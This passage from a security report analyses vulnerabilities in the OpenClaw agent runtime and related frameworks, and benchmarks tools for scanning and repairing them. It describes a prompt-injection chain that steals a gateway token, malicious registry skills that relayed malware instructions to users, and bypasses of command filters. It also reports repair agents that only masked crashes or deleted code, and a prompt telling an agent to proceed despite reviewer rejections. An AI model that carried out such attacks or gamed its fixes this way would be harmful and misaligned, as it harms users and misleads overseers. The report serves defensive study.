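| Tool dispatch | 69 | 14.7% | Execution, privilege escalation, impact |
| Container | 39 | 8.3% | Privilege escalation, impact |
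| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% | Initial access, context manipulation, impact |
| Model context | 11 | 2.3% | Context manipulation, execution |
| Host operating system | 3 | 0.6% | Impact |
| Model provider | 2 | 0.4% | Context manipulation, execution |
| Messages between agents | 1 | 0.2% | All six |

The gateway also has the most serious findings, 7 critical and 47 high. The researchers judged the stages in the last column for each surface as a whole, so the table does not show how many advisories belong to each stage.

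The 2.3% for model context understates the share of attacks that involve prompt injection, because an attack that starts with an injected instruction and then uses a faulty check in the gateway counts under the gateway. OpenClaw's definition of a vulnerability also lowers the figure. Its policy excludes reports that somebody wrote malicious text into the agent's memory files, which the agent later retrieved, because anyone who can edit those files already has the owner's access.

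The study's detailed analysis of individual surfaces is also out of date. The totals in the table run to April, but this analysis uses a February snapshot of 190 advisories, with 35 for the channels, 40 for the gateway and 7 for plugins and skills. The snapshot is hard to match to the waves of advisories, since the first had 73 and the first two together had 223. The counts of particular mistakes in the channels, below, therefore date from February.

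Zhang and colleagues also give a severity breakdown for the 446 advisories whose vulnerable code they could recover: 12 critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. They left out 130 advisories because they couldn't find the fix and 26 because the affected files contained no code their scanners could read. An appendix puts the number of advisories with a traceable fix at 365, which is inconsistent with the 446, so the sample's exact make-up is a little uncertain.

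The 446 advisories cover 84 kinds of weakness in the CWE catalogue. The most common by far, with 77 advisories, is incorrect authorization (CWE-863), in which the program checks permission but reaches the wrong answer. Path traversal, in which a file path leads outside the folder the program meant to allow, accounts for 31, and command injection for 30. Improper access control follows with 21, and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker chooses the address a server contacts, with 20. All of these are familiar from ordinary web software, but OpenClaw has to make an unusual number of permission decisions because it receives commands from many messaging platforms, other agents and a model that strangers can influence.

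### Repairing an allowlist that trusted display names

One of those wrong answers concerned who could give the agent orders. The owner can list the permitted senders for each messaging platform. Nextcloud Talk, a chat program, gives every user a permanent ID and a display name that the user can change at any time, and OpenClaw accepted a match on either one. If the owner had permitted "alice", any other user on that server could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders.

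The Telegram adapter had a similar flaw. Each Telegram account has a permanent numeric ID and an optional username. If a user gave up a username, whoever claimed it next would have gained any access that an OpenClaw owner had granted to the previous holder.

The developers had deliberately allowed matching by username as a convenience. One of their automated tests checked that the flawed behavior worked. It sent a group message from a sender whose username was on the list and passed if the message got through. When they fixed the flaw, the developers renamed the test and reversed the expected result, so it now passes only if the message is blocked. The test will fail if somebody later brings back matching by username.

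The fix mostly removed code. The developers deleted the comparison with the username or display name, leaving only the permanent ID. In the Nextcloud adapter, they also removed "name" from the kinds of match the function could report, so any code that still relied on a name match would cause a compile error and be easy to find.

The fix alone would have locked out everyone whom existing owners had permitted by Telegram username. The developers therefore extended OpenClaw's repair command, which now looks up the Telegram account behind each listed username and writes the account's permanent number into the settings.

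This migration has a weakness that Suwansathit and colleagues do not discuss. Telegram can only supply the account that holds the username now, so if a stranger had already claimed an abandoned username, the tool would give that stranger permanent access. An owner who runs the tool should compare the resulting numbers with those of the people they meant to permit, and check the agent's history for orders from anyone else.

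### The same mistake in one channel after another

Thirteen of the 35 channel advisories in the February snapshot involve this mistake. Besides Telegram and Nextcloud Talk, it affected Google Chat, Feishu, Discord, Matrix, iMessage and others. Ten more advisories concern webhooks, the automatic messages a platform's server sends to OpenClaw. Some adapters accepted these without verifying their signatures, often because they exempted traffic from the same machine or through a proxy. In the remaining twelve, an adapter leaked credentials, for instance into its logs, or passed unfiltered content from the platform into the prompt.

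Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repetition to developers writing each adapter separately for its platform, without a shared function for checking identity or signatures. Each fix was correct for its own adapter but left the others unchanged. Attackers can therefore read the published fix for one platform and try the same attack on others.

They argue that a single shared identity check would have prevented all thirteen bypasses. That is plausible, because every affected platform documents which of its fields are permanent. But later advisories suggest that the check would not have been enough. NixOS records that in versions from 2026.3.22 until 2026.6.6, the ID of a WhatsApp group could satisfy a list meant for individual senders with elevated rights. A rule against changeable display names would not necessarily have caught this, because the flaw was accepting a group's ID in place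 of a sender's.

Other adapters checked senders too late or not at all. GitLab's *GHSA-792q-qw95-f446* (2026) describes how Signal message reactions could enter the agent's queue before OpenClaw checked the sender. In GCVE's *CVE-2026-53833* (2026), a command in the adapter for the Chinese messenger QQ let senders change settings without the explicit permission it should have required. *openclaw vulnerabilities*, a list by the security company Kodem, includes a flaw that let Telegram's interactive buttons bypass the list of people allowed to give commands.

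A shared function does not help when an adapter fails to call it. A sturdier design would have the gateway refuse any incoming event that has not passed the shared check, so that a forgotten call blocks a message instead of letting it in. But a mistake in the shared check would then affect every platform at once, so the check would need much more thorough testing than any single adapter.

The project seems to be moving towards shared checks in at least one area. The security roadmap on OpenClaw's blog has a section on fs-safe, the project's work on file access boundaries. This is a reasonable place to begin, since path traversal is the second most common weakness in Zhang and colleagues' sample. According to the roadmap, some of the planned work has landed and some is still research.

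### The command policy and its repeated bypasses

OpenClaw's command policy evaluates commands based on their text, like the filters in the GuardFall survey. The project's advisories document how maintainers fixed the resulting bypasses one at a time.

OpenClaw's developers fixed three bypasses between 22 and 24 February. In the first, OpenClaw and the shell joined a command split over two lines differently, so OpenClaw did not detect a second command embedded in the text. The policy now rejects such commands without trying to interpret them.

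The second involved BusyBox and Toybox, programs that bundle many small tools, including a shell, in one file. When the owner permanently approved one command that used the bundled shell, OpenClaw stored the approval for the whole bundle, and an attacker could use that shell to run anything. The fix added a module that works out which tool inside the bundle a command will start. If the module finds a tool it can't handle safely, OpenClaw stores no approval.

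The third affected `sort`, which puts lines of text in order but has an option that starts another program. OpenClaw blocked that option's full name but not the shortened forms that `sort` also accepts. The developers made the policy expand shortened names before checking them and reject any it doesn't recognise. OSV's *GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives this flaw a CVSS score of 8.8.

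More bypasses followed. *Multiple vulnerabilities in OpenClaw* (2026), a Cybersecurity Help bulletin of 1 May covering 31 flaws, separately lists the same `sort` option written out in full. It affected only owners who had added `sort` to the list of safe programs. Kodem's list includes encoded PowerShell commands that the allowlist check could miss. Another GCVE record, CVE-2026-42435, covers a way to change the shell's behavior by setting variables along with the command. It affects releases from 2026.2.22 up to, but not including, 2026.4.12. Release 2026.2.22 dates from when the maintainers were fixing the three earlier bypasses, so one of those fixes may have introduced the new flaw, though the record does not establish this.

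Suwansathit and colleagues suggest running permitted programs directly, without a shell. This would have stopped the first bypass, because no shell could rewrite the command after OpenClaw had checked it. It would not have stopped the other two, because BusyBox itself selects which tool to run and `sort` itself expands its options. A sandbox is again the more dependable protection against those.

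OpenClaw's sandbox was also vulnerable, because OpenClaw passed container settings to Docker, the software that runs the containers, without checking them. Anyone who could influence the settings, for example through a malicious plugin, could give the container access to Docker's control interface and so take over the host. The fix added 691 lines and removed six. It includes a new module that checks which host folders a container may open and rejects any on a list of sensitive ones.

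All containers now go through one check, so this repair is more structural than those to the command policy. But the check is still a denylist. The version that Suwansathit and colleagues reproduce blocks system folders and Docker's control interface but not ordinary users' home folders, where people often keep passwords and keys. A stricter check would permit only the project folder unless the owner added others. GitHub reports that users complained about tighter workspace restrictions of this sort, and Steinberger calls it "a hard game to find the right balance" between convenience and safe defaults.

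### A label for messages from other agents

One fix addressed a weakness specific to language models. OpenClaw's agents can message each other, and the runtime stored these messages as if the user had typed them. An attacker who misled one agent could therefore use it to give another agent orders in the user's name.

Model providers accept only a few fixed speaker roles, so the developers kept the "user" role for these messages and added a separate record of where each one came from: an outside user, another session or the system itself. When the runtime rebuilds a conversation, it places a short note in front of messages from other sessions. It also leaves those messages out when it selects material for long-term memory.

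The memory rule is a firmer measure than the note because it is ordinary code, while the note is only more text in the prompt. Suwansathit and colleagues propose labelling every piece of text in the prompt this way, including skills and tool results, and having the runtime use the labels to decide which tool calls to allow. That would come close to Willison and Bista's rule for limiting a model's privileges, but the runtime often can't tell which piece of text led to a particular call.

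### Combining flaws into a takeover

Suwansathit and colleagues also show how an attacker could have combined three flaws in and around the gateway to take over the owner's machine. OpenClaw's components connect to the gateway with a token, a secret that lets its holder issue commands. Two places in the code accepted a gateway address from a tool call, and OpenClaw sent the token while opening the connection. An attacker could therefore have obtained the token by getting the model to supply an address the attacker controlled, for instance through prompt injection.

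The attacker could then log in to the real gateway with the stolen token. The third flaw was that the gateway let anyone with a token change the list of approved commands through the same route that ran commands, so the attacker could add a program to the list and run it with the owner's privileges.

The developers changed OpenClaw to ignore a supplied address in one of the two places and, in the other, to accept only the local gateway or the remote one that the owner has set up. They also removed the functions for reading and changing approvals from the gateway's command route. These fixes do not invalidate a token that has already leaked, so an owner who suspects an attack also has to replace the token, a step LiteLLM's makers missed with their master key.

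The study describes this chain as three advisories of moderate or high severity, but its conclusion calls all three moderate. Its references list only two advisory numbers, one of which covers both address flaws. Either of those flaws seems to have been enough to expose the token, so an attacker probably needed two flaws rather than three. That would make the chain easier to carry out than the study describes.

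A team that scores each flaw separately under CVSS could underestimate such a pair. As an illustration, suppose an analyst decides that the address flaw requires no privileges or user interaction and exposes only confidential data, which gives it a score of 7.5. The approvals flaw gives complete control, but it scores 7.2 if the analyst treats possession of the token as a high privilege. Both scores are "high". Scored as a single attack that needs no privileges at the start and ends in complete control, the pair gets 9.8, which is "critical". A company that fixes critical flaws within days and high ones within a month could therefore leave both flaws open for weeks.

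OpenClaw's severity guide rates flaws by the boundary an attacker crosses. In OpenClaw's *Incident response*, critical flaws include those that let an unauthenticated attacker bypass such a boundary and gain far-reaching control. The OpenClaw documentation reserves "high" for verified bypasses with limited preconditions. By these definitions, the complete chain would probably be critical, but somebody has to notice that the two reports belong together, which is hard when 150 arrive in twelve days. Recording in each advisory what an attacker needs to exploit the flaw and what they gain from it would help, because maintainers could then search for flaws whose result is another flaw's precondition.

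In one later case, the maintainers did take an earlier step of an attack into account. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) concerns a function through which the agent could change protected settings. Only the owner could use it, which would normally favour a lower score. The maintainers kept the severity at "high" because the model "is not a trusted principal" and this check separated the model from the owner's settings. They assumed, in effect, that an attacker might already control what the model writes. This seems the right assumption for any function that a model can call.

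### Malicious skills in the registry

Some attackers used malicious skills instead of exploiting flaws in OpenClaw's code. A ClawHub skill called yahoofinance was presented as a source of stock-market data. Its instructions included directions for Windows and Mac users to get an additional program that the skill supposedly needed. The agent passed these directions on, and a user who followed them installed malware.

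Suwansathit and colleagues describe the attack in their summary as running entirely within the model's context, but in their detailed account the user starts the program. The command policy checks only commands that go through OpenClaw, so it could not help. The files in the registry contained only text and links, not malware, so a scan of the files alone would have found little. The lie was convincing because it came from the user's own assistant.

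*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub in its first audit, about 12%, and that later reports raised the total to 1,184. The later total can't be converted to a percentage without knowing how many skills the wider search covered.

Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that the registry review skills before publication and sign them, and that the runtime identify third-party instructions to the model. Signing would stop anyone from altering a skill after publication, but it would not have stopped yahoofinance, which was already malware when its author uploaded it. Review therefore matters most for skills like this. OpenClaw has announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a service that checks files and links for malware. Whether this helps against such skills depends on whether the check follows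 the links in a skill's instructions, and whether anyone repeats it after an attacker changes the linked content.

### Exposed installations and products built on OpenClaw

According to Zhang and colleagues, the security company Bitsight reported that tens of thousands of agent installations were reachable from the internet and open to remote code execution. Radical Notion says that none of OpenClaw's CVEs is in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. This is only mildly reassuring, because the catalogue covers only confirmed cases and the malicious skills caused damage without any CVE.

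Many people also use OpenClaw under another name, and Li and colleagues classify more than 50 derivatives. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 attack tests on OpenClaw and five derivatives from the Chinese companies Zhipu, Tencent, Moonshot, MiniMax and Volcano Engine. All six carried out a substantial share of the harmful tasks. Attempts to explore a system, for example by listing its accounts and services, succeeded more than 65% of the time on average.

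The surrounding software made a large difference even with the same model. With Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw completed 8.33% of the tests that involved moving to other machines on the network, while Moonshot's KimiClaw completed 66.67%. These percentages would match one and eight successes in twelve tests, so the exact values mean little, but the gap is wide. Wang and colleagues attribute it to KimiClaw's more extensive tools and looser controls.

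Their tests measure how the agents behave under attack, not which of OpenClaw's published flaws the other products inherited or how quickly each company adopts the fixes. That information matters for products like KimiClaw, which forwards requests from Moonshot's website to an OpenClaw gateway, either in the cloud or on the user's own computer. A user who knows the product only as KimiClaw may not realise that an OpenClaw advisory applies to that gateway.

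## Automated scanning and repair of agent software

A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw could search its copy of the code for the mistakes described in the 602 published advisories. Doing this by hand would take a long time, but static scanners can automate part of the work. They read source code without running it and report passages that match known kinds of mistake. OpenClaw should suit such a tool because its developers made the same identity mistake in one channel adapter after another.

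Zhang and colleagues used OpenClaw's advisories to measure how well scanners work on an agent's runtime. Their framework ClawAudit, from June 2026, adds agent-specific rules to two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL. Semgrep compares code with templates of risky code. CodeQL turns a program into a database and runs queries on it, so a rule can also check whether a protective step appears elsewhere in the same function.

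### ClawAudit's five trust boundaries

To decide what the rules should look for, Zhang and colleagues started from STRIDE, a standard list of six kinds of threat. They applied it to the points where the runtime takes in data it does not control and then uses its own authority. They left out attacks on the integrity of logs and overload attacks that appear only while a program runs. The remaining threats led to five trust boundaries, each with a check that the runtime should make before it continues.

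| Boundary | Question | Typical weakness | Semgrep rules | CodeQL rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text entering the prompt | Is this text safe to place among trusted instructions? | Hostile text in memory | 3 | 4 |
| Values passed to execution | Is this value safe to pass to the program that executes it? | Command injection | 5 | 3 |
| Actions on files and resources | Does the action stay inside its sandbox, folder and size limit? | Path traversal | 14 | 12 |
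| Data leaving the system | Is this address, log line or error message safe to send? | Passwords in logs | 13 | 7 |
| Callers of a function | May this caller use this function? | Missing authorization | 9 | 4 |

Three further Semgrep rules for web pages bring the totals to 47 and 30.

One rule checks for unsafe use of the agent's working folder name in prompts. Some runtimes copy this name into the system prompt. Because a folder name can contain line breaks and other characters that disturb the prompt's structure, whoever chose it could add instructions to the prompt. The rule reports a variable with a name such as `workspaceDir` inside a prompt template unless the surrounding code calls a function that cleans the text. It therefore works only if developers use conventional variable names.

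### Results on advisories the rules had not seen

Zhang and colleagues split 446 advisories by publication date. They wrote the rules from the 229 published before 1 April 2026. After finishing the rules, they collected the other 217 and ran the test on them once. This guards against rules that only recognise the examples they came from.

Semgrep detected 47 of the 217 held-out advisories (21.7%) with its standard rules and 145 (66.8%) with ClawAudit's rules added. The added rules raised CodeQL's detections from 30 (13.8%) to 163 (75.1%). Results were similar on the older advisories, at 65.5% for Semgrep and 79.0% for CodeQL. The standard rules mostly target the mistakes of conventional web applications. For example, Semgrep's standard rules found none of the fifteen flaws in which a link inside a permitted folder led to a file outside it, while ClawAudit's rules found thirteen.

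Splitting the advisories by date does not make the two groups fully independent, because they all come from one project. A file with a flaw in February may have had another in April, and a rule written for the first could flag the file again. Zhang and colleagues expect many of the rules to work on other agents but have not tested this.

### Why matching whole files flatters the result

Zhang and colleagues counted an advisory as detected if the scanner reported anything in any file that the fix later changed, even if the report concerned a different line and a different weakness. They chose this lenient test because fixes often move code around, so a comparison by line would reject some correct detections. The test can still miss a detection if the cause is in a file that the fix did not change.

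A scanner that flags more code is likely to do better on the lenient test, because it is more likely to flag something in the right file. On the complete OpenClaw code, CodeQL's standard rules produced 216 findings, and the version with ClawAudit produced 3,756, about seventeen times as many. The number of held-out advisories detected rose only about fivefold, and some of the additional detections are probably accidental. The scanners also ran only on the files that each fix had changed, so the test did not measure false alarms in other files.

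Part of the gain is probably still real, since the new rules cover operations that the standard ones ignore. Running the same rules on the repaired files would show how much, because a finding that remains after the fix probably had nothing to do with the flaw. The benchmark doesn't include this comparison, so 75.1% is the share of advisories for which CodeQL flagged a relevant file. The share for which it found the actual flaw may be much lower.

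### The work of checking the findings

Zhang and colleagues also scanned the 5 June version of OpenClaw's code, which had 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files. Semgrep reported 3,473 findings in production code and CodeQL reported 3,756. One reviewer checked 25 findings from each scanner and judged three from each (12%) to be real. The reviewer counted a finding as real if the code matched the weakness the rule describes, but did not establish that anyone could exploit it.

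If the 12% rate of real findings held across each tool's full list, Semgrep's would contain about 417 real findings and 3,056 false alarms, and CodeQL's about 451 and 3,305. A developer would have to read about eight findings for each real one. At an assumed ten minutes per finding, reviewing Semgrep's list alone would take one person 579 hours, or more than fourteen working weeks.

The true share of findings that are real is probably below 12%. The reviewer's sample was spread across the rules instead of being proportional to each rule's number of findings, so it underrepresented the rules with the most findings. All six real findings came from six narrow rules, and the rules with the most findings produced no real ones in the sample. One of these rules flags code that builds a file path from a variable whose name suggests user input. Such variables often hold trusted settings, or the program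 checks them in another file that the rule does not read.

Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the narrow rules and using the broad ones only with further analysis. A team could also scan just the code each change touches, which would give developers a few findings at a time while they still remember what they wrote.

A short list of findings can also mislead, because some queries may not have finished. On the full OpenClaw code, 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard queries did not finish within four hours each. These included the queries for command injection and for requests to an address the attacker chooses, both common among OpenClaw's flaws. A team that sees no findings of these kinds should check whether the queries finished.

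### Weaknesses that rules miss

Rules work best on flaws that look alike wherever they occur, such as using a file path without checking where it leads. They work poorly on incomplete denylists, which let disguised commands past several agents' filters. Even with ClawAudit, Semgrep detected 37.5% of these flaws and CodeQL 50%. In code, a denylist with a missing entry looks just like a complete one, and a scanner has no way to determine what the developer meant to block.

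Access-control flaws are often hard to identify from code alone. Whether a function that fetches a conversation by its number is flawed depends on who owns the conversation and who is asking, and the code may not contain either fact. For flaws that let a user reach someone else's data by supplying a different identifier, Semgrep reached 50% and CodeQL 60%. CodeQL did better on incorrect authorization in general, at 80.5%, probably because many of the flawed functions should have called a check that exists elsewhere in OpenClaw under a recognisable name.

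### Four agents compared with an operating system

Some protections are missing, so a scanner has no faulty line to report. In May 2026, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps by comparing agents with operating systems. The model is like a user whom an attacker may have deceived, and the runtime is like the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls what each program may do. A kernel keeps one user out of another's files no matter what either types, and the paper argues that a runtime should enforce limits on its model just as strictly.

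Researchers tested OpenClaw and three similar agents with sixteen attacks, delivered through a malicious skill or a message from a chat contact. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which they reset before every attack. A monitor in the operating system recorded what happened on the machine, so the result did not depend on the agent's own report. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

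| Agent | Design | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside Nvidia's restricted container | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Rewrite with a focus on security | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Deliberately small program | 7 | 8 | 1 |

IronClaw's count is low partly because four of the attacks target features it lacks. The comparison is also slightly uneven because OpenClaw ran without a sandbox, as it does by default, while Nanobot ran with one. Nanobot's sandbox is also off by default, but the researchers turned it on because its documentation recommends this. All five attacks aimed at sandboxing succeeded against OpenClaw and failed against Nanobot, so this choice accounts for much of the difference between the two.

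The researchers were surprised by OpenClaw's result because the project has a formal threat model and some policy enforcement. They found "blatant gaps" between its documented security roadmap and its code. For example, OpenClaw's security audit, which is supposed to catch malicious code, looks for a JavaScript function that runs text as code. The audit recognises only one way of laying out the call and misses other valid ones. The command filters have the same weakness. Anyone assessing an agent should therefore test each protection that its documentation promises.

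The other agents also had gaps in their protection. IronClaw runs many of its tools in a sandbox, but an attacker could still change its configuration. In every agent except Nanobot, an attacker could also alter the log files, which investigators would need after an incident.

Two attacks worked against all four agents. One extracted data from another user's session, and the other made the agent send messages to people outside the conversation. Pirch and colleagues found no protection against either. Fixing the first requires redesigning part of the runtime to keep each user's sessions and files separate. Before that, someone has to decide that the agent will serve people who must not see each other's data.

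### SHIELDS: repairing system settings

Once a team has confirmed its findings, it can ask an AI agent to fix them. The easiest to hand over are probably those whose correct result is already written down. For example, the US Defense Information Systems Agency publishes checklists of secure operating system settings, and the OpenSCAP scanner can test a machine against them, such as the host on which a company runs its agents.

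*SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for repairing such findings, developed at the defence contractor L3Harris and Texas A&M University. One agent sorts the findings and a second proposes a repair. Two more review the plan, one for quality and one for possible damage to the machine. After the repair, OpenSCAP retests that one setting, and a pass counts as success. If the test fails, the repair agent can use the error messages to try again, up to three attempts in all.

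The best of six models fixed 110 of 150 findings (73.3%) on the largest test machine. On the smallest machine, with 11 to 18 findings, the models fixed only 7.7% to 36.4%. Hamara and colleagues suggest that the larger machines had more mechanical problems, such as wrong file permissions and outdated packages. The 73.3% rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of findings. The paper also describes the largest machine as having about 250 initial findings but reports results for 150, without explaining the difference. The same 110 repairs would be 44% of 250.

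The paper doesn't report how often repairs broke something. A setting can pass its test while an application that relied on the old setting stops working. The reviewing agents are supposed to prevent this, and the main text says every repair needs their approval. But the appendix includes an instruction for the repair agent to go ahead with its best plan after three rejections. On a production machine, the agent should stop after the third rejection and send the finding to a person. The machine would also need a reliable way to undo changes, and the paper lists a formal rollback system as future work.

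A fixed filter keeps all findings about disk partitions and file systems away from the agents, because a mistake there could destroy data or leave the machine unable to start.

### PatchBench: fixes that only stop the reported crash

Repairing program code is harder because there is usually no checklist with the right answer. The common test is to rerun the program on the input that crashed it and see whether it crashes again. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this test misses. The benchmark has 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, where a small mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite memory.

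In one example, the compiler for mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, sometimes packaged a function's arguments incorrectly, and mruby crashed at runtime when it tried to read them. The agent added a check at the place of the crash. This stopped the reported crash but didn't fix the compiler, so other functions could still crash in the same way, and some programs would run without an error and produce wrong results.

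To pass PatchBench, a repaired program must safely handle the input that caused the original crash and many related inputs that also crashed the unrepaired program. On harmless inputs, it must give the same output as a version that the researchers repaired correctly, without new memory errors. It must also pass the project's own tests. To keep agents from reciting a published fix, PatchBench moves each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrites the code around it. This precaution seems sensible, since about a quarter of the agents' fixes on an older benchmark closely resembled the developers' own.

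Across eleven agents, an average of 83.1% of fixes stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% also passed the tests with related crashing inputs and the tests of normal behavior. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks and solved 59.2%. It failed the tests with related inputs in 18.3% of tasks and the tests of normal behavior in 29.1%, and failed both in some tasks. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the share it solved only to 61.5%.

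Shen and colleagues examined the 81 cases in which Codex's fix stopped the crash but failed another test. In 41 of them, Codex had added a check near the crash that did not cover other routes to the same flaw. Other agents' fixes did more obvious damage. One agent avoided an overflow in nDPI, a program that analyses network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

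A fix that fails a test of normal behavior may have left the original flaw in place rather than broken something new. In 18 cases, Codex's fix failed only the comparison of outputs, and the researchers found that none of the 18 had repaired the flaw. Often, the original mistake still produced the wrong output but no longer caused a crash. Teams that test only for crashes would have accepted these fixes.

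Some bad fixes passed even the full set of tests. A manual review found that 7.1% of the passing Codex fixes left part of the cause in place, which would lower Codex's result to about 55%. However, the researchers chose flaws whose cause lies away from the crash, so agents would probably do better on an ordinary mix. Maintainers of a real project also have no correctly repaired version to compare a fix with. They can compare outputs before and after the fix, but a person then has to judge which differences were intended.

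### CWE-bench: finding the flaw as well as fixing it

PatchBench gives the agent the input that causes the crash. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), which the company Collinear AI published in November 2026, requires the agent to find the flaw first. It places new flaws in real open-source projects and gives agents only the code and a description of what an attacker might try. Its 250 tasks cover eight programming languages and 185 kinds of weakness, including prompt injection. These weaknesses are closer to those in an agent's production stack than PatchBench's memory errors are.

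A fix counts as successful if it blocks the researchers' attacks and the project's existing functions still pass their tests. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate, at 67.1% of attempts, and three other agents were within three percentage points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 57.6% of its attempts, which cost four cents each, compared with $1.85 for Claude, so routine audits with such agents are already affordable.

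With four attempts per task, Claude solved 79.2% of tasks at least once. It succeeded every time on 132 tasks, sometimes on 66 and never on 52. A company that ran the agent four times would not necessarily match the 79.2% rate, because the benchmark uses hidden tests to identify successful attempts. On tasks like the 66, a company without good tests of its own would have several plausible fixes and no reliable way to choose between them.

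Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues do not report how many failed fixes left the flaw open and how many broke the software. They also count refusals by the model's provider as failures, for example when a safety filter blocks the request. The results therefore show how often an agent delivered a usable fix, but not how dangerous the unusable ones were.

The hardest tasks involved trust boundaries and request handling, where the best agent succeeded in 58.3% of attempts. Authentication and session tasks were next, at 59.8%. These groups include checks on where a request comes from and who is making it, and many of OpenClaw's flaws arose in those checks. Agents did much better on cryptography and secrets, where the best one reached 79.5%.

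### Which repairs need a person

An agent can reasonably repair a finding on its own if somebody has already defined the correct result, a program can test for it, and the team can undo the change. Wrong file permissions and outdated packages usually meet these conditions. The team should still try the repair on a copy of the machine and run its applications there, since passing a settings scan doesn't show that they still work.

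An agent can write the fix for code flaws that follow a recognisable pattern, such as path traversal, but a developer should review it before release. Automatic release would be reckless because the best agents fail on roughly a third or more of benchmark tasks. The reviewer needs tests that cover variants of the attack and normal use, and should check whether the change removes the cause or only blocks the reported attack.

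When a repair depends on what the software should allow, a person has to decide that first. This applies to most questions of who may give an agent orders, whose data it may read, and which commands a list should forbid, and to repairs that remove a feature or could destroy data. Existing tests can't settle these questions. One of OpenClaw's tests required matching by Telegram username, so an agent told to keep all the tests passing would have had to preserve it.

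## LangGraph, Langflow and Ruflo: repairing flaws in agent frameworks

Patching a flaw in an agent framework does not always complete the repair, because an attacker may already have copied keys or changed the agents' stored memory. LangGraph, Langflow and Ruflo, three popular open-source frameworks, all had flaws that let an attacker run commands on the server.

### LangGraph: a database injection that leads to code execution

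Developers use LangGraph, made by LangChain, to build agents that work through a task in many steps. Its checkpointer saves the agent's state in a database after each step so the agent can resume later. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), a report for the security company Check Point, describes three flaws in the checkpointer. An attacker can combine two of them to achieve remote code execution.

The first is an SQL injection (CVE-2025-67644). An application can request an agent's past states from LangGraph and filter them, for example by user. LangGraph's checkpointer for SQLite, a small database program, pasted the filter's field names into the SQL command, as Lilli did. An attacker who could choose a field name could add a made-up row to the query results without writing to the database, and LangGraph would load that row as a saved checkpoint.

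The second flaw (CVE-2026-28277) is in how LangGraph loads checkpoints. The database stores each checkpoint as bytes, which LangGraph has to turn back into Python objects, a step called deserialization. LangGraph used a compact format, MessagePack, and had extended it to cover more kinds of object. For some of these, the saved data consisted of the names of a module and a function in it, plus an argument. To restore the object, LangGraph loaded the module and called the function with that argument. It accepted any function, so an attacker could use the made-up row to call one that runs operating system commands.

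LangGraph already disabled pickle, Python's format for saved objects, by default. Loading a pickle file can run code, and the MessagePack extension reintroduced that danger.

The full attack worked only if a team self-hosted LangGraph, used the SQLite checkpointer and let users control the filter. The checkpointer for Redis, another database, had a similar injection flaw (CVE-2026-27022) under the same hosting and filter conditions, but Porat demonstrates code execution only with SQLite. LangGraph has more than 50 million downloads a month, but nobody has published an estimate of how many installations met all the conditions.

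LangChain's managed cloud service was safe from the attack because it stores checkpoints in PostgreSQL, and LangGraph's code for that database did not have the filter flaw. But Porat also found places in both the SQLite and PostgreSQL checkpointers where LangGraph inserted numbers, such as the maximum number of results, directly into SQL commands. Python doesn't enforce that such a value is a number, so text could have got through. LangChain replaced these commands with parameterised queries.

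Check Point reported all three main flaws on 19 November 2025.

| Flaw | Fixed version | Release date | Days after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, SQLite checkpointer | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 | 10 December 2025 | 21 |
| Injection, Redis checkpointer | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 | 20 February 2026 | 93 |
| Unsafe loading | langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.1 | 5 March 2026 | 106 |

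Porat's summary lists a different package, langgraph 1.0.10, as the fix for the loading flaw. Updating the main package may not update the others, so a team should check the installed version of each.

Fixing the SQLite injection first was sensible because it was the part an outsider could reach, and closing it broke the chain. But for another twelve weeks, the loader would still have run code from any checkpoint an attacker supplied by other means, such as write access to the database. A team that installed only the December update still has that weakness.

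The severity scores barely reflect the flaws' combined effect. The Hacker News' *LangGraph Flaw Chain Exposes Self-Hosted AI Agents to Remote Code Execution* lists 7.3 (high) for the SQLite injection and 6.8 (medium) for the loading flaw. Neither is critical on its own, as with the OpenClaw flaws that together allowed a takeover. Several researchers found both flaws independently in November and December 2025, so attackers could probably have found them too.

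An intruder on such a server gets whatever the agent can use, including, according to an article in Express Computer, keys for model providers, past conversations, customer records and internal databases. The article also reports Check Point's advice to require a login for agent infrastructure, limit the agent's privileges and rely less on long-lived credentials. The login would have kept strangers away from the history function, and the other two measures would have reduced what an intruder could take.

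### Langflow: attacks within a day of disclosure

Check Point published its detailed account of the LangGraph attack about three months after the last fix, which gave users time to update. Users of Langflow, a framework for building agent workflows, had much less time, because the first known attempts to exploit a critical flaw came less than a day after its disclosure.

The flaw, CVE-2026-33017, let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. It became public on 17 March 2026. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit it within 20 hours on its honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attackers. Sysdig also recorded an attacker extracting sensitive data shortly before the 25-hour mark.

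Sysdig recorded these times from attacks on its own decoys, so they show how quickly attackers began trying but not how many companies they stole from. Someone may also have attacked a real server earlier without Sysdig seeing it.

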